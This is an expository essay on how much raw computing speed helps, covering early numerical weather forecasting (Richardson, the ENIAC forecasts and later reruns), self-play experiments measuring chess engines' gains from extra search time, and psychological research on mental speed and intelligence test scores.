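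Speed could have helped Richardson in another way. If he had taken many short steps, the gravity waves would have made his results noisy, but the average pressures would have been reasonable. The fastest of these waves travel at about 300 metres per second and cross 200 km in about eleven minutes. A step can't be much longer than that, so a six-hour forecast would have required more than thirty steps, each computed for far more than two columns. One man with a slide rule could not have done this. A faster machine running Richardson's procedure would have repeated his mistake, but it would also have made a better procedure practical.

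Another solution was to simplify the equations, which did not require a machine. In 1908 Felix Exner, working in Vienna, assumed that a steady west wind carried the pressure pattern along, and he added a correction for heating. The pressure changes he calculated for four hours of an evening in 1895 agreed reasonably well with the observations. His method was too limited for general use, but this forecast was much more accurate than the one Richardson produced with a far longer calculation.

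### The ENIAC forecasts of 1950

In 1946 John von Neumann set up a project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to forecast the weather by computer, and he later persuaded the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead it. The institute's computer was late, so the group borrowed ENIAC. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann, 1950) explains that the full equations would have needed time steps of 15 minutes or less. A one-day forecast would have taken nearly 100 steps, too many for ENIAC.

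They treated the atmosphere as a single layer instead, and used the rule

d(*ζ* + *f*)/d*t* = 0.

Here *ζ* is the spin of a parcel of air relative to the ground, *f* is the spin it has because the Earth is turning, and d/d*t* is the rate of change as the parcel moves with the wind. The sum of *ζ* and *f* stays the same, so if a parcel drifts north, *f* increases and *ζ* has to decrease. Because this equation has no gravity waves among its solutions, it avoided Richardson's problem and allowed much longer time steps. The group began with one-hour steps, then found that three-hour steps gave practically the same forecasts, so a one-day forecast took eight steps.

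The starting data were the heights at which the air pressure is 500 hPa, roughly five and a half kilometres up. These heights form a surface whose slope gives the wind, and the wind gives the air's spin. The program worked out how the wind would carry the spin, found the heights that matched the new pattern of spin, and repeated the process. The grid had 19 by 16 points, spaced about 736 km apart. A finer grid over the same area would have needed more points than ENIAC's memory could handle.

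Five meteorologists arrived at Aberdeen in March 1950 and worked for 33 days and nights with only brief interruptions. They produced four 24-hour forecasts for days in January and February 1949. Each took about 24 hours to compute, so the method would have given no advance warning even if they had used it on current weather.

Charney and colleagues wrote that handling punched cards took up much of the time, but they gave no exact share. The four forecasts used about 100,000 cards. At the rates given earlier for ENIAC's equipment, punching them would take almost 17 hours and reading them another 14, or about a third of the four days in total. People also had to sort and merge the cards between operations. The arithmetic required about a million multiplications and divisions. At ENIAC's original speed, a million multiplications would take only about three-quarters of an hour, although divisions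 took longer and the 1948 conversion had slowed the machine. The group thought that a well-practised routine could cut a forecast to 12 hours on the same machine.

Charney later said that the forecasts' slowness hardly mattered, since it was "purely a technological problem". Two years afterwards, the institute's own computer made the same prediction in five minutes. Bjerknes, the Norwegian physicist whose programme for scientific forecasting Richardson had followed, held a similar view before the First World War. He expected that a calculation might take longer than the weather itself, but thought that getting it to agree with the facts would be the scientific victory. Both men were right about the science, but a forecast can only help a sailor decide whether to leave harbour if it arrives before the storm.

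### The same forecasts on a laptop and a phone

The group had judged its forecasts by eye. It called the one for 5 January uniformly poor, because in it a deep depression over the United States moved too slowly and lost its shape. The forecasts for 30 and 31 January were better. The one for 13 February was hard to check because most of the changes happened over or near the oceans, where observations were sparse.

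In *The ENIAC Forecasts*, Lynch (2008) reran all four ENIAC forecasts on a laptop with the original procedure. He took the starting data from a modern reconstruction of past weather, so his results are very similar to the originals but not identical. The main part of each forecast took about 30 milliseconds, roughly a three-millionth of ENIAC's time. In *Forecasts by PHONIAC*, Lynch and Lynch (2008) converted the program to run on a Nokia 6300 mobile phone and repeated the 5 January forecast. It took less than a second and matched the laptop's forecast to within a centimetre of height, with the depression still moving too slowly.

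| Machine | Time for a 24-hour forecast | Warning left |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1950 | about 24 hours | none |
| ENIAC with a practised routine (estimate) | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| The Princeton institute's computer, about 1952 | 5 minutes | 23 hours 55 minutes |
| Nokia 6300, 2008 | under 1 second | almost 24 hours |

Doubling ENIAC's speed would have given 12 more hours of warning. The phone was at least 300 times as fast as the Princeton computer, but the extra speed added less than five minutes. Once a forecast comfortably meets its deadline, finishing the same calculation sooner helps very little.

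Lynch also scored the rerun forecasts against persistence, the assumption that the weather will not change. He then tried adding a small term that Charney's group had left out of their equation. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the height of the 500 hPa surface and the S1 score, which measures errors in its slopes. Lower is better for both.

| Forecast from | Error in metres: no change | 1950 equation | Amended equation | S1: no change | 1950 equation | Amended equation |
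|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 95 | 113 | 107 | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| 30 January | 115 | 99 | 89 | 63 | 46 | 44 |
| 31 January | 89 | 93 | 88 | 58 | 46 | 45 |
| 13 February | 81 | 82 | 72 | 50 | 39 | 37 |

The 1950 equation beats persistence on height error in only one of four cases, though it does better on slopes, which matter more because they determine the wind. The amended equation beats persistence on height in three of the four. Lynch thinks Charney's group might have used it and obtained better forecasts. Speed had made the task possible, but running the same procedure three million times faster did not improve the forecasts, while changing one equation did. Lynch acknowledges that four forecasts are a small sample.

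Speed did make the better equation easier to find, because Lynch could test it in moments, whereas Charney's group would have needed considerable effort to try an alternative. In *M-ENIAC*, Brecht and Bihlo (2023) instead changed how the equation was solved. They recreated the forecasts with neural networks trained to satisfy the equation, and report that the networks solve it more accurately than the ENIAC scheme.

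### Faster machines and better models

Charney's group blamed the coarse grid for much of the error on 5 January, but a finer grid requires a much faster computer. Halving the spacing gives four times as many points and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work increases eightfold. A grid a hundred times finer takes about a million times the work, even with a single layer, which could use up most of the speed gained between ENIAC and a laptop.

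More calculation did not always give better forecasts. In the 1950s several groups built models with two or three layers, which were more realistic and needed more computing. According to Lynch, the early ones did consistently worse than the single-layer equation, and forecasters went back to it for regular use. Later models returned to equations much like Richardson's, but they balanced the starting data and slowed the gravity waves so that longer time steps were safe. They also used far better observations, including some from radiosondes, which are balloon-borne instruments that radio back measurements as they rise. Lynch estimates that the useful range of forecasts has grown by about a day per decade.

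The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has regularly run a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. AIFS learned from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes over six hours, and it repeats that step to forecast further ahead. Richardson's six-hour step failed because he assumed the rate of change at a single instant would hold for the whole period, whereas AIFS estimates the total change over the six hours. It still needs a good estimate of the current weather as its starting point.

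## Chess programs on faster machines

Chess allows a cleaner test of speed than firing tables or weather forecasts. An experimenter can play two copies of a program against each other, give one copy more time, and use the score to measure how much the extra time helps. Doubling the time has the same effect as doubling the machine's speed, because either way the same program carries out twice as many steps before each move.

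### How a program looks ahead

A chess program builds a tree of possible positions. Each legal move leads from the current position to a new one, each reply leads to another, and so on. Programmers measure the tree's depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* plies ahead means examining about 35<sup>*d*</sup> positions.

No program can follow every line of play to the end of the game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10<sup>47</sup>. A machine examining 70 million a second would need more than 10<sup>31</sup> years to see each of them once, and a machine a thousand times faster would still need more than 10<sup>28</sup>. Programs therefore stop after some number of plies and estimate which side has the better position.

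*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains how Stockfish, a leading free program, evaluated positions at the time. It scored features such as each side's remaining pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the kings, multiplied each score by a weight, and added up the results. The sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange, since a player who has just won a pawn may be about to lose a queen, so the program played out the captures first. It then worked back up the tree of possible moves, assuming that each player would choose their own best move, a method called minimax.

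Much of the tree can't affect the choice of move. Suppose White has examined move A and found that Black's best reply leaves the game level. White then examines move B and finds that the first reply wins a bishop for Black. B is worse than A whatever Black's other replies do, so the program can skip them. Alpha-beta pruning applies this rule throughout the tree and always gives the same answer as the full search. If the program examines the best moves first, it needs to search only about the square root of the full number of positions. Eight plies at 35 moves each make about 2.3 trillion positions, which would take nine hours at 70 million positions a second. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta needs about three million, which takes a twentieth of a second.

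If each further ply multiplies the work by *b*, a search of *d* plies takes about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> steps. A machine that is *s* times faster can therefore search

log(*s*) / log(*b*)

plies deeper in the same time. A thousandfold gain buys about two plies at *b* = 35, and about four at *b* = 6, roughly the best that alpha-beta can do. The machine has to become many times faster for each ply, so the value of speed depends on how much one more ply improves the play.

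### Belle against Belle

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured this with Belle, a chess machine that won the computer world championship in 1980. Players' strength is given in Elo points. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

of the available points, counting a draw as half. A lead of 100 points means a score of 64%, and a lead of 200 means 76%.

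*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) summarises Thompson's matches. In 1982 Thompson played versions of Belle against each other that differed only by one ply of search depth, from three plies to eight, with 20 games in each match. The deeper version gained an average of 246 rating points per ply. A second experiment, with Joe Condon in 1983, covered four to nine plies and showed a gain of 217 points per ply. If each extra ply took about five and a half times the work, or two and a half doublings, each doubling of speed was worth roughly 100 points.

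In Thompson's matches, the gains hardly shrank as the search got deeper, though most researchers had assumed they would. Other researchers got similar results with their own programs. In 1994 Mysliwietz tested the program Zugzwang by changing its number of processors, which strictly speaking raises throughput rather than the speed of each processor, and measured a gain of 109 rating points per doubling over nine doublings.

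Heinz objected that none of these experiments had enough games to support its estimate. By his formula, a 15–5 result could reflect a true advantage of anywhere from about 40 to about 480 rating points. He thought each match needed at least 1,000 games, so he ran seven matches, totaling 14,650 games, between two copies of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program. One copy always searched a ply deeper than the other. The deeper-searching copy's advantage rose from 159 points at six plies to 169 at seven, then fell with every further ply, to 84 at twelve.

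### What a doubling buys

Fritz's extra plies took different amounts of time, so doubling the time is a more direct test. In about 2016, a computer-chess hobbyist who posts as fastgm ran this test in *Doubling of time control*, matching two copies of the program Komodo 9.3 on a single processor core, one with twice as much time as the other. Each match had 3,000 games, with the copies playing each of 1,500 opening positions twice and switching colors for the second game.

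| Time per game for the slower copy | Time per game for the faster copy | Average depth of the faster copy | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 17.2 plies | 144 |
| 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 19.0 | 133 |
| 40 seconds | 80 seconds | 20.6 | 112 |
| 80 seconds | 160 seconds | 22.4 | 101 |
| 160 seconds | 320 seconds | 24.3 | 93 |
| 320 seconds | 640 seconds | 26.2 | 73 |
| 640 seconds | 1,280 seconds | 28.1 | 59 |
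| 1,280 seconds | 2,560 seconds | 29.9 | 51 |

The copies also received a little extra time for each move, which doubled too. Each doubling added about 1.8 plies of search depth at every level, but the added plies improved results less and less. The first doubling let the faster copy score about 70% against the slower one, and the last let it score 57%. The gains from all eight doublings, a 256-fold increase in speed, add up to 766 rating points. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) reports a similar decline in experts' estimates of the gain per doubling, from 50 points ten years earlier to about 30.

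Draws explain part of the decline. Two strong copies draw more often, and every draw pulls the score towards 50%, even if the faster copy almost never loses. One reader of fastgm's post said the results exposed a fundamental flaw in the Elo model. *Useful data*, a page of measurements by the Stockfish project, provides evidence for the effect of draws. Stockfish 17 (2024) led Stockfish 14 (2021) by 108 points in short games from balanced openings, but only 72 when the games were six times longer. The lead grew from 155 to 205 on another measure the developers use, which compares how often each program wins a pair of games from the same opening and ignores tied pairs.

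Returns still diminish when draws are left out, though less sharply than in the Elo figures. In the Fritz matches, the deeper copy won 5.6 games for each loss at seven plies but only three at twelve.

The Stockfish page also compares speed with throughput. In an older test of 1,000 games, eight times as much thinking time gained 218 points, about 73 per doubling. Running eight processor threads in parallel for the normal time gained only 179 points, about four-fifths as much, because the threads partly repeat each other's searches.

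### New programs on slow hardware

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied heavily on speed. It examined about 200 million positions a second with much the same kind of search as Belle's, and reportedly looked about 12 plies ahead in the middlegame. In the early 1980s, Thompson had estimated that a program would need to look 12 or 13 plies ahead to compete for the world title.

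By 2014 some strong players believed that chess programs had improved only because computers were faster. The chess writer Albert Silver tested this in *Komodo 8* (2014) by running that year's Komodo on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program of 2006, on a desktop computer. The desktop was about 50 times as fast, judging by how long Komodo took to reach 20 plies on each. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games are very few, and readers objected that a program from 2006 might not make good use of a processor from 2014. Still, if faster hardware explained all the improvement, Komodo should have lost badly.

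Larger experiments support the same conclusion. By one estimate, Stockfish 8, released in 2016, would play at about 3,000 Elo on a 1997 home computer. The estimate adds up the points the program loses each time its speed is halved. This method is rough, but the result suggests that Kasparov could have lost to an ordinary PC in 1997 if somebody had written the program. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in short games, and about 16 times as long in longer ones. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the tests of longer games gave Stockfish 14 at most eight times as long, and Stockfish 17 was still ahead.

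New programs improve mainly by skipping more of the tree. In null-move pruning, the program tries letting a player pass instead of moving. Passing is nearly always worse than the best move, so if the player's position is still very good afterward, the program treats the line as good for that player and stops searching it. Programs also search unpromising moves less deeply. Unlike alpha-beta, these shortcuts can give wrong results. Null-move pruning fails in zugzwang, where a player would be better off passing but has to move.

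The savings are large. *Some fun with Komodo 8*, a forum post, reports 100 games between Komodo 8 and Shredder 6 of 2002, both limited to ten plies. The result was nearly even, so a ply was worth about as much to one program as to the other. But Shredder examined 2.3 million positions on average to search that far, and Komodo only 64,000. Shredder's work grew by a factor of about 2.9 per ply. For Stockfish 17, the figure is about 1.5 over a search of 49 plies, and at that rate a thousandfold gain in speed buys about 17 plies instead of two. (The program examines most moves much less deeply than this, so they are not full plies like Belle's.)

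### AlphaZero and networks that do not search

In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero, a program that examined far fewer positions. Silver and colleagues describe how it uses a neural network in place of the hand-written evaluation. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The search mostly explores moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. The network started with random settings and learned by playing itself, given only the rules. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the result better and to give higher probabilities to the moves the search had favored.

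AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. In 100 games at a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* reports complaints that Stockfish had been handicapped while AlphaZero ran on a supercomputer. DeepMind (2018) responded with a 1,000-game match that gave each player three hours plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* adds that AlphaZero stayed ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's time and fell behind only with a thirtieth.

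In these matches, AlphaZero did much more arithmetic for each position than its opponent, so positions per second is a poor measure of their relative speed. It also ran on four chips built for neural networks, which DeepMind acknowledged are not directly comparable with other hardware. The matches therefore do not show a better method winning on slower hardware. They do show that examining more positions is not always the best use of computing power. AlphaZero could give up nine-tenths of its time against the same opponent and still win more games than it lost.

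Programmers have since combined the two approaches. In 2020, Stockfish adopted a small, fast neural network to evaluate positions, and the first version with the network was about 170 rating points stronger than the previous version in very short games. Stockfish's main rival is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026. According to *Chessformer* (2026), a better network alone raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points. Versions of Leela with such networks have beaten Stockfish in several tournaments.

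A strong network can play chess well without searching. A DeepMind team trained one with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict Stockfish 16's evaluations, and had it choose moves without looking ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) claims that level only against human opponents and reports that the network remained weaker than Stockfish 16. In October 2026, *CHSM8* (2026) rated the same network at about 2,505 against chess engines, at 23 milliseconds a move. The network had learned from a program that does search, so much of the searching took place before the game began.

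Adding search to a network still helps a great deal. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested a single network with different amounts of search. It played at 1,658 Elo with none and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move, but the last tenfold increase added only 137 points, or about 41 per doubling. A smaller network, trained to copy the first, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches. The larger network scored higher with 10,000, though each of its searches takes more computation.

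### One more bit

The engineer Robert Marks argues in Mind Matters' *Moore or Less* that faster computers help only marginally with AI methods that require search, including the training of neural networks. He imagines a computer that takes a year to search every combination of 100,000 bits. A machine twice as fast could search every combination of 100,001 bits in that year, because each extra bit doubles the number of combinations. Forty doublings would make the computer more than a trillion times faster but add only 40 bits. A trillion computers working in parallel would do no better.

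Marks is right about exhaustive search. His rule is the formula given earlier with *b* = 2, and each full ply of chess, at 35 moves, takes about five bits. But his example makes the gain look smaller than it would be in practice, because no computer could search 100,000 bits in a year. A machine that tries a billion combinations a second gets through about 55 bits in a year, and forty more would take it to 95.

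The argument also leaves out how much playing strength the extra depth adds. Searching one ply deeper raised Belle's rating by more than 200 points, enough to score about 75% against the shallower version. A small increase in depth can therefore improve results considerably, at least until the returns diminish.

Most AI methods avoid exhaustive search. In reply to such arguments, *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while a useful program can accept a good answer in an ordinary case. One of its examples is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The number of possible routes grows explosively with the number of cities, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Chess programs also beat every human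 player while searching only a tiny fraction of the whole game.

Training a neural network also works without an exhaustive search of its possible settings. AlphaZero's training measured the network's error and changed all the settings slightly in the direction that reduced it. Generating the training games took some 5,000 specialised chips about nine hours, so a single chip would have needed around five years. Marks argues that better algorithms come from human creativity, which he thinks no computer can have. People did invent AlphaZero's learning procedure, but the chess knowledge that made it strong came from the training computation.

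His limit still applies in some places. Even with faster chips, nobody will be able to determine by brute force whether perfect play from the starting position ends in a draw, as most experts believe. Selective search follows the same law with a smaller *b*. Komodo gained about 1.8 plies each time its speed doubled, so searching 18 plies deeper would take a machine about a thousand times as fast, and another 18 would take a machine a thousand times faster again. If perfect play is a draw, a program that never makes a losing mistake can't be beaten, however fast its opponent is.

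### Playing faster and playing more intelligently

Suppose that a sacrifice wins back the lost piece only on the thirteenth ply. A program that searches twelve plies finds only the loss and rejects the move, while the same program on a faster machine has time to search the thirteenth and plays it. The opponent can't tell whether the move came from insight or from searching one ply deeper. Most games soon reach a position that nobody has seen before, so the faster copy is better at solving unfamiliar problems, though only in chess. On this view, it plays more intelligently, almost regardless of how it finds its moves.

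Thompson, who had done as much as anyone to make chess machines fast, was disappointed by what researchers had learned from them. In a foreword of May 1990, reproduced in *ComputerChess History*, he wrote that chess was "steadily yielding to the onslaught of technology". He hoped that Go would become the "Drosophila of artificial intelligence" where chess had failed. Biologists learned much of what they know about heredity from the fruit fly Drosophila, and researchers were supposed to learn about thought from chess in the same way.

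Those who share his disappointment often judge a player by how little it needs to search. VentureBeat reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said a human grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision. Kasparov welcomed AlphaZero for the same reason. In *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, he said its approach was closer to the selective, human-like one that Claude Shannon and Turing had hoped for than to brute force.

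Searching deeper doesn't help a program that only counts pieces recognize a fortress, a position in which the weaker side has set up a barrier that the stronger side can never break through. The program rates the stronger side as ahead at ten plies and still ahead at thirty, because the material stays the same. A person can see that the barrier will hold and the game will be drawn. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network finds the only move that reaches a fortress and correctly judges the position as drawn.

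A faster machine makes a chess program play better, but it does not widen the range of problems the program can solve. Deep Blue could not have played draughts even if it had run a thousand times faster. DeepMind used one learning procedure, AlphaZero, to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. This is better evidence of general ability, though DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game.

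## Human mental speed and intelligence test scores

The chess experimenters could run one program at two speeds, but nobody can do this with people, because no two people have the same brain. Psychologists have instead timed people on very simple tasks and found that faster people score slightly higher on intelligence tests. It is much harder to establish whether speed is the reason.

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as pattern puzzles. Psychologists call whatever the tests have in common general intelligence, or *g*. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that much of *g* comes from speed. According to this theory, which Schmitz and Wilhelm (2019) explain in *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*, people who carry out the elementary steps of thinking faster should do better on hard problems, because those problems need many such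 steps. The steps include taking in information, accessing short-term memory and retrieving facts from long-term memory. One version of the theory, described in *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence*, traces intelligence to the speed at which nerve cells conduct signals.

Francis Galton looked for a link between reaction times and mental ability around the end of the nineteenth century. According to *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* (Schubert and Frischkorn, 2020), he found none because his measurements were imprecise and he lacked the necessary statistical methods.

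### Reaction time and inspection time

Reaction time is the delay between a signal and a person's response. Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023) measured it with the Hick task in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*. A person watches one, two or four rectangles on a screen. After one to two seconds, a plus sign appears in one of them, and the person presses the matching key as fast as possible. The 200 participants took 263 milliseconds on average with one rectangle, 321 with two and 402 with four.

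Inspection time is the shortest time a person needs to see a figure to judge it reliably. The figure, such as two lines of unequal length, flashes onto a screen, and a pattern then covers it so that no afterimage remains. The person can take as long as they like to say which line was longer, so finger speed doesn't affect the measurement. In a small study, *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence*, inspection time averaged about 50 milliseconds.

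Neither task measures speed alone. Tsukahara and colleagues (2025) found that inspection time is related to how well people control their attention, especially how well they sustain it. Someone whose mind has wandered can miss a brief flash even if their brain is fast.

### How strong the link is

Sheppard and Vernon (2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*. The average correlation between mental speed and test scores was −0.24, as Goecke, Schmitz and Wilhelm (2021) report in *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability*. The correlation is negative because people with higher scores tended to have shorter reaction times. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, so measured speed accounts for about 6% of the variation in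 test scores.

Intelligence test scores correlate more strongly with speed on harder tasks. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* reports that the correlations between intelligence and reaction time in Sheppard and Vernon's review range from −0.22 for responding to a single signal to −0.4 for choosing among eight.

A newer analysis, *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule*, combined 19 studies with 3,767 participants and separated each person's fastest responses from their slowest. The table omits the minus signs from the correlations and adds the chance that the faster of two random people also has the higher test score. If both measures follow a bell curve, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π for a correlation of size *r*.

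| Speed measure | Correlation | Share of variation | Faster person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures, 2008 review | 0.24 | 6% | 58 times in 100 |
| One signal, 2008 review | 0.22 | 5% | 57 |
| Eight choices, 2008 review | 0.40 | 16% | 63 |
| Fastest responses, newer analysis | 0.18 | 3% | 56 |
| Average responses, newer analysis | 0.28 | 8% | 59 |
| Slowest responses, newer analysis | 0.33 | 11% | 61 |

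The last three rows are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of Jensen's theory. If intelligence depended on how fast the nerves can work, a person's fastest responses should predict test scores best, but they are the weakest predictor. Slow responses may partly reflect lapses of attention.

Some researchers report much larger correlations when they use a measure from the diffusion model instead of raw reaction time. The model treats a simple decision as a gradual build-up of evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of two answers. It separates the rate of build-up, called the drift rate, from the person's caution and from the time spent seeing the signal and pressing the key. Schubert and Frischkorn cite correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 between drift rate and intelligence. They also describe a study that timed brain waves in three tasks. The timing of the later waves, which go with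 evaluating a signal and choosing a response, explained about 80% of the differences in intelligence, while the timing of the early sensory waves explained none.

These figures suggest that bright people are quicker at only some kinds of thinking. But the brain may achieve a high drift rate by extracting more useful evidence at each step, which would be a difference in method, rather than by carrying out more steps per second.

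### Timed tests

Many intelligence tests have a time limit, which can inflate the correlation between mental speed and test scores. Suppose two people could solve the same 15 puzzles given an afternoon, but in four minutes one solves all 15 and the other only 12. Their scores would suggest a difference in reasoning, although they differ only in pace. A researcher who compares such scores with reaction times is partly comparing one measure of speed with another.

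Borter and colleagues estimated how much time pressure contributes to the correlation between reaction time and reasoning scores. Their participants took a reasoning test in four parts, each lasting three or four minutes. The team assumed that time pressure increasingly affects answers towards the end of each part, where people start to leave questions unanswered, and used this pattern to separate time pressure from reasoning. This reduced the correlation with reaction time from −0.42 to −0.32, which means the shared variation fell from about 18% to 10%. Time pressure therefore accounted for only part of the correlation. Earlier studies disagree about the effect of time limits. One found a stronger correlation when the test was timed, while another found a slightly but not significantly stronger one when it was untimed.

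The team also split reaction time in the Hick task into a basic part, which did not depend on the number of choices, and a part that grew with that number. After they accounted for time pressure, reasoning had almost no correlation with the basic part (−0.07) but a fairly strong correlation with the part that grew (−0.48). Most participants were university students with above-average scores, so the figures may differ for the wider population.

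### The nicotine experiment

All this evidence is correlational. Testing whether speed causes intelligence requires changing a person's speed and seeing whether their test score changes too. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Faster, but not smarter*, using nicotine given through the skin.

*Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract of the same experiment, describes a double-blind design in which 47 participants each took the tests both with nicotine and with a placebo. Comparing each person's own scores removes most of the effect of differences between brains, so the experiment is the nearest equivalent to running one chess program at two speeds.

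To check that nicotine made people faster, the team used the Sternberg task, in which a person memorises a short list of items and then decides whether another item was on it. They measured reaction times and the delay before the P3, a brain wave that appears roughly a third of a second or more after a signal and is associated with evaluating it.

| Measure | Result with nicotine | *p* value | Share of variance explained (ω²) |
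|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | 0.026 | 8% |
| Delay before the P3 | Shorter | 0.010 | 12% |
| Intelligence test score | No significant change | 0.078 | 5% |

A *p* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nicotine had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The *p* values were below this threshold for both measures of speed but not for intelligence. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence, and suggested that some structural property of the brain affects both.

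That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The *p* value for intelligence narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the estimated effect was not much smaller than the effect on reaction time. The team did not state in the conference abstract whether scores under nicotine were slightly higher or slightly lower, and the two results would mean very different things. Nicotine also affects attention and memory, not just speed.

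The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Suppose nicotine made people faster by a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ. If the ordinary correlation of 0.24 were entirely due to speed raising scores, scores should rise by 0.24 × 1/3 × 15, or about 1.2 IQ points, since one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. A study of 47 people could easily miss that. If speed explained 80% of the differences in intelligence, as the brain-wave study might suggest, the gain should be about 4.5 points, which would be much harder to miss. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that speed is not the main cause of intelligence, but only weak evidence against a small effect.

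### Slower on hard problems

People with higher intelligence test scores sometimes take longer to answer. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, analysed data from 1,176 participants in the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study. The participants had taken a test of 24 increasingly difficult pattern puzzles with no time limit. Those with higher general intelligence were faster on separate tests of simple speed but took longer to reach correct answers on the puzzles.

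The test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers reached harder questions, which take everyone longer. To check whether this explained their slower times, the team compared people question by question. High scorers gave correct answers faster than low scorers on the first eight questions but were slower on the other sixteen.

To explain this, the team built computer models of the brains of 650 participants. Each model had 379 regions, connected according to that person's scans. Signals between regions can excite or inhibit the receiving region, and the balance determines how closely their activity rises and falls together. The team adjusted this balance in each model until its activity matched the person's scans.

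They then connected the models to a small decision circuit in which two groups of simulated cells stand for two possible answers. As evidence arrives, each group strengthens itself and suppresses the other until one wins. When the input was weaker and more closely synchronised, the circuit took longer to decide, so it took in more evidence and made fewer mistakes. With stronger, less synchronised input, it often decided early on little evidence. In the slower mode, working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, was also harder to overwrite. This helps with a long puzzle, where partial results must be kept until they are needed, but hinders tasks that require quick switching.

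The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Across individuals, average synchrony between brain regions correlated only 0.13 with solving time, accounting for less than 2% of the variation, and had practically no correlation with general intelligence. Schirner and colleagues reported much higher correlations, such as 0.77 between puzzle scores and the accuracy of the simulated circuit, but these used averages over groups of people, which hide most individual differences. They acknowledge that many other mechanisms might explain the same data.

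The behaviour may have simpler causes. High scorers may be more willing to keep working on a hard puzzle. Because the comparison used only correct answers, some of the low scorers' quick ones may have been lucky guesses.

A person can take longer on a puzzle without thinking more slowly, because the time spent is the number of steps divided by the steps per second. High scorers may take more steps, such as checking a second rule before answering. A chess program likewise plays better when it has longer to search. If high scorers' brains ran faster, they could do the same careful work in less time.

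### Why faster people score higher

The first explanation, Jensen's, is that speed produces intelligence directly. The nicotine result counts against a strong version of this explanation. So does the finding, cited by Schirner and colleagues, that training people to be faster does not improve their performance on tasks they have not practised.

The second possibility is that speed and intelligence both depend on something else in the brain. A likely candidate is white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions. Thicker, better insulated fibres carry signals faster, and denser bundles increase throughput by carrying more signals at once. Sheppard and Vernon also found that speed and IQ are correlated largely because the genetic influences on them are correlated. This is consistent with a common cause, but also with genes that raise intelligence by making people faster.

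The third explanation is that speed helps by reducing the load on working memory. Suppose a person must complete four more steps before using a partial result that fades from memory after two seconds. At 0.6 seconds a step, the steps take 2.4 seconds, so the person forgets the result before using it. At 0.4 seconds a step, they take 1.6 seconds, so the person can still use it. Schubert and Frischkorn describe studies that followed children over time and fit this account. In these studies, changes in white matter led to changes in speed, then in working memory, then in reasoning.

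Working memory depends on more than speed, however. Goecke and colleagues gave 115 people reaction tasks that required keeping two, four or six arbitrary pairings in mind, such as which symbol goes with which key. How well people coped with the extra pairings helped predict their working memory capacity, even after the team controlled for general speed.

The second explanation, with part of the third, seems to fit the evidence best. Well-connected brains are probably both faster and better at holding and relating information, and speed then helps a little because people finish the work before their memories fade.

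### From small differences to a thousandfold gain

People differ far less in speed than machines do. In the Hick task with four rectangles, participants' average times ranged from 224 to 600 milliseconds, after the team reduced the three slowest averages to 600. That is a factor of 2.7, or fewer than one and a half doublings, whereas a thousandfold gain in speed is about ten. A weak correlation within the narrow human range cannot be extended that far in either direction.

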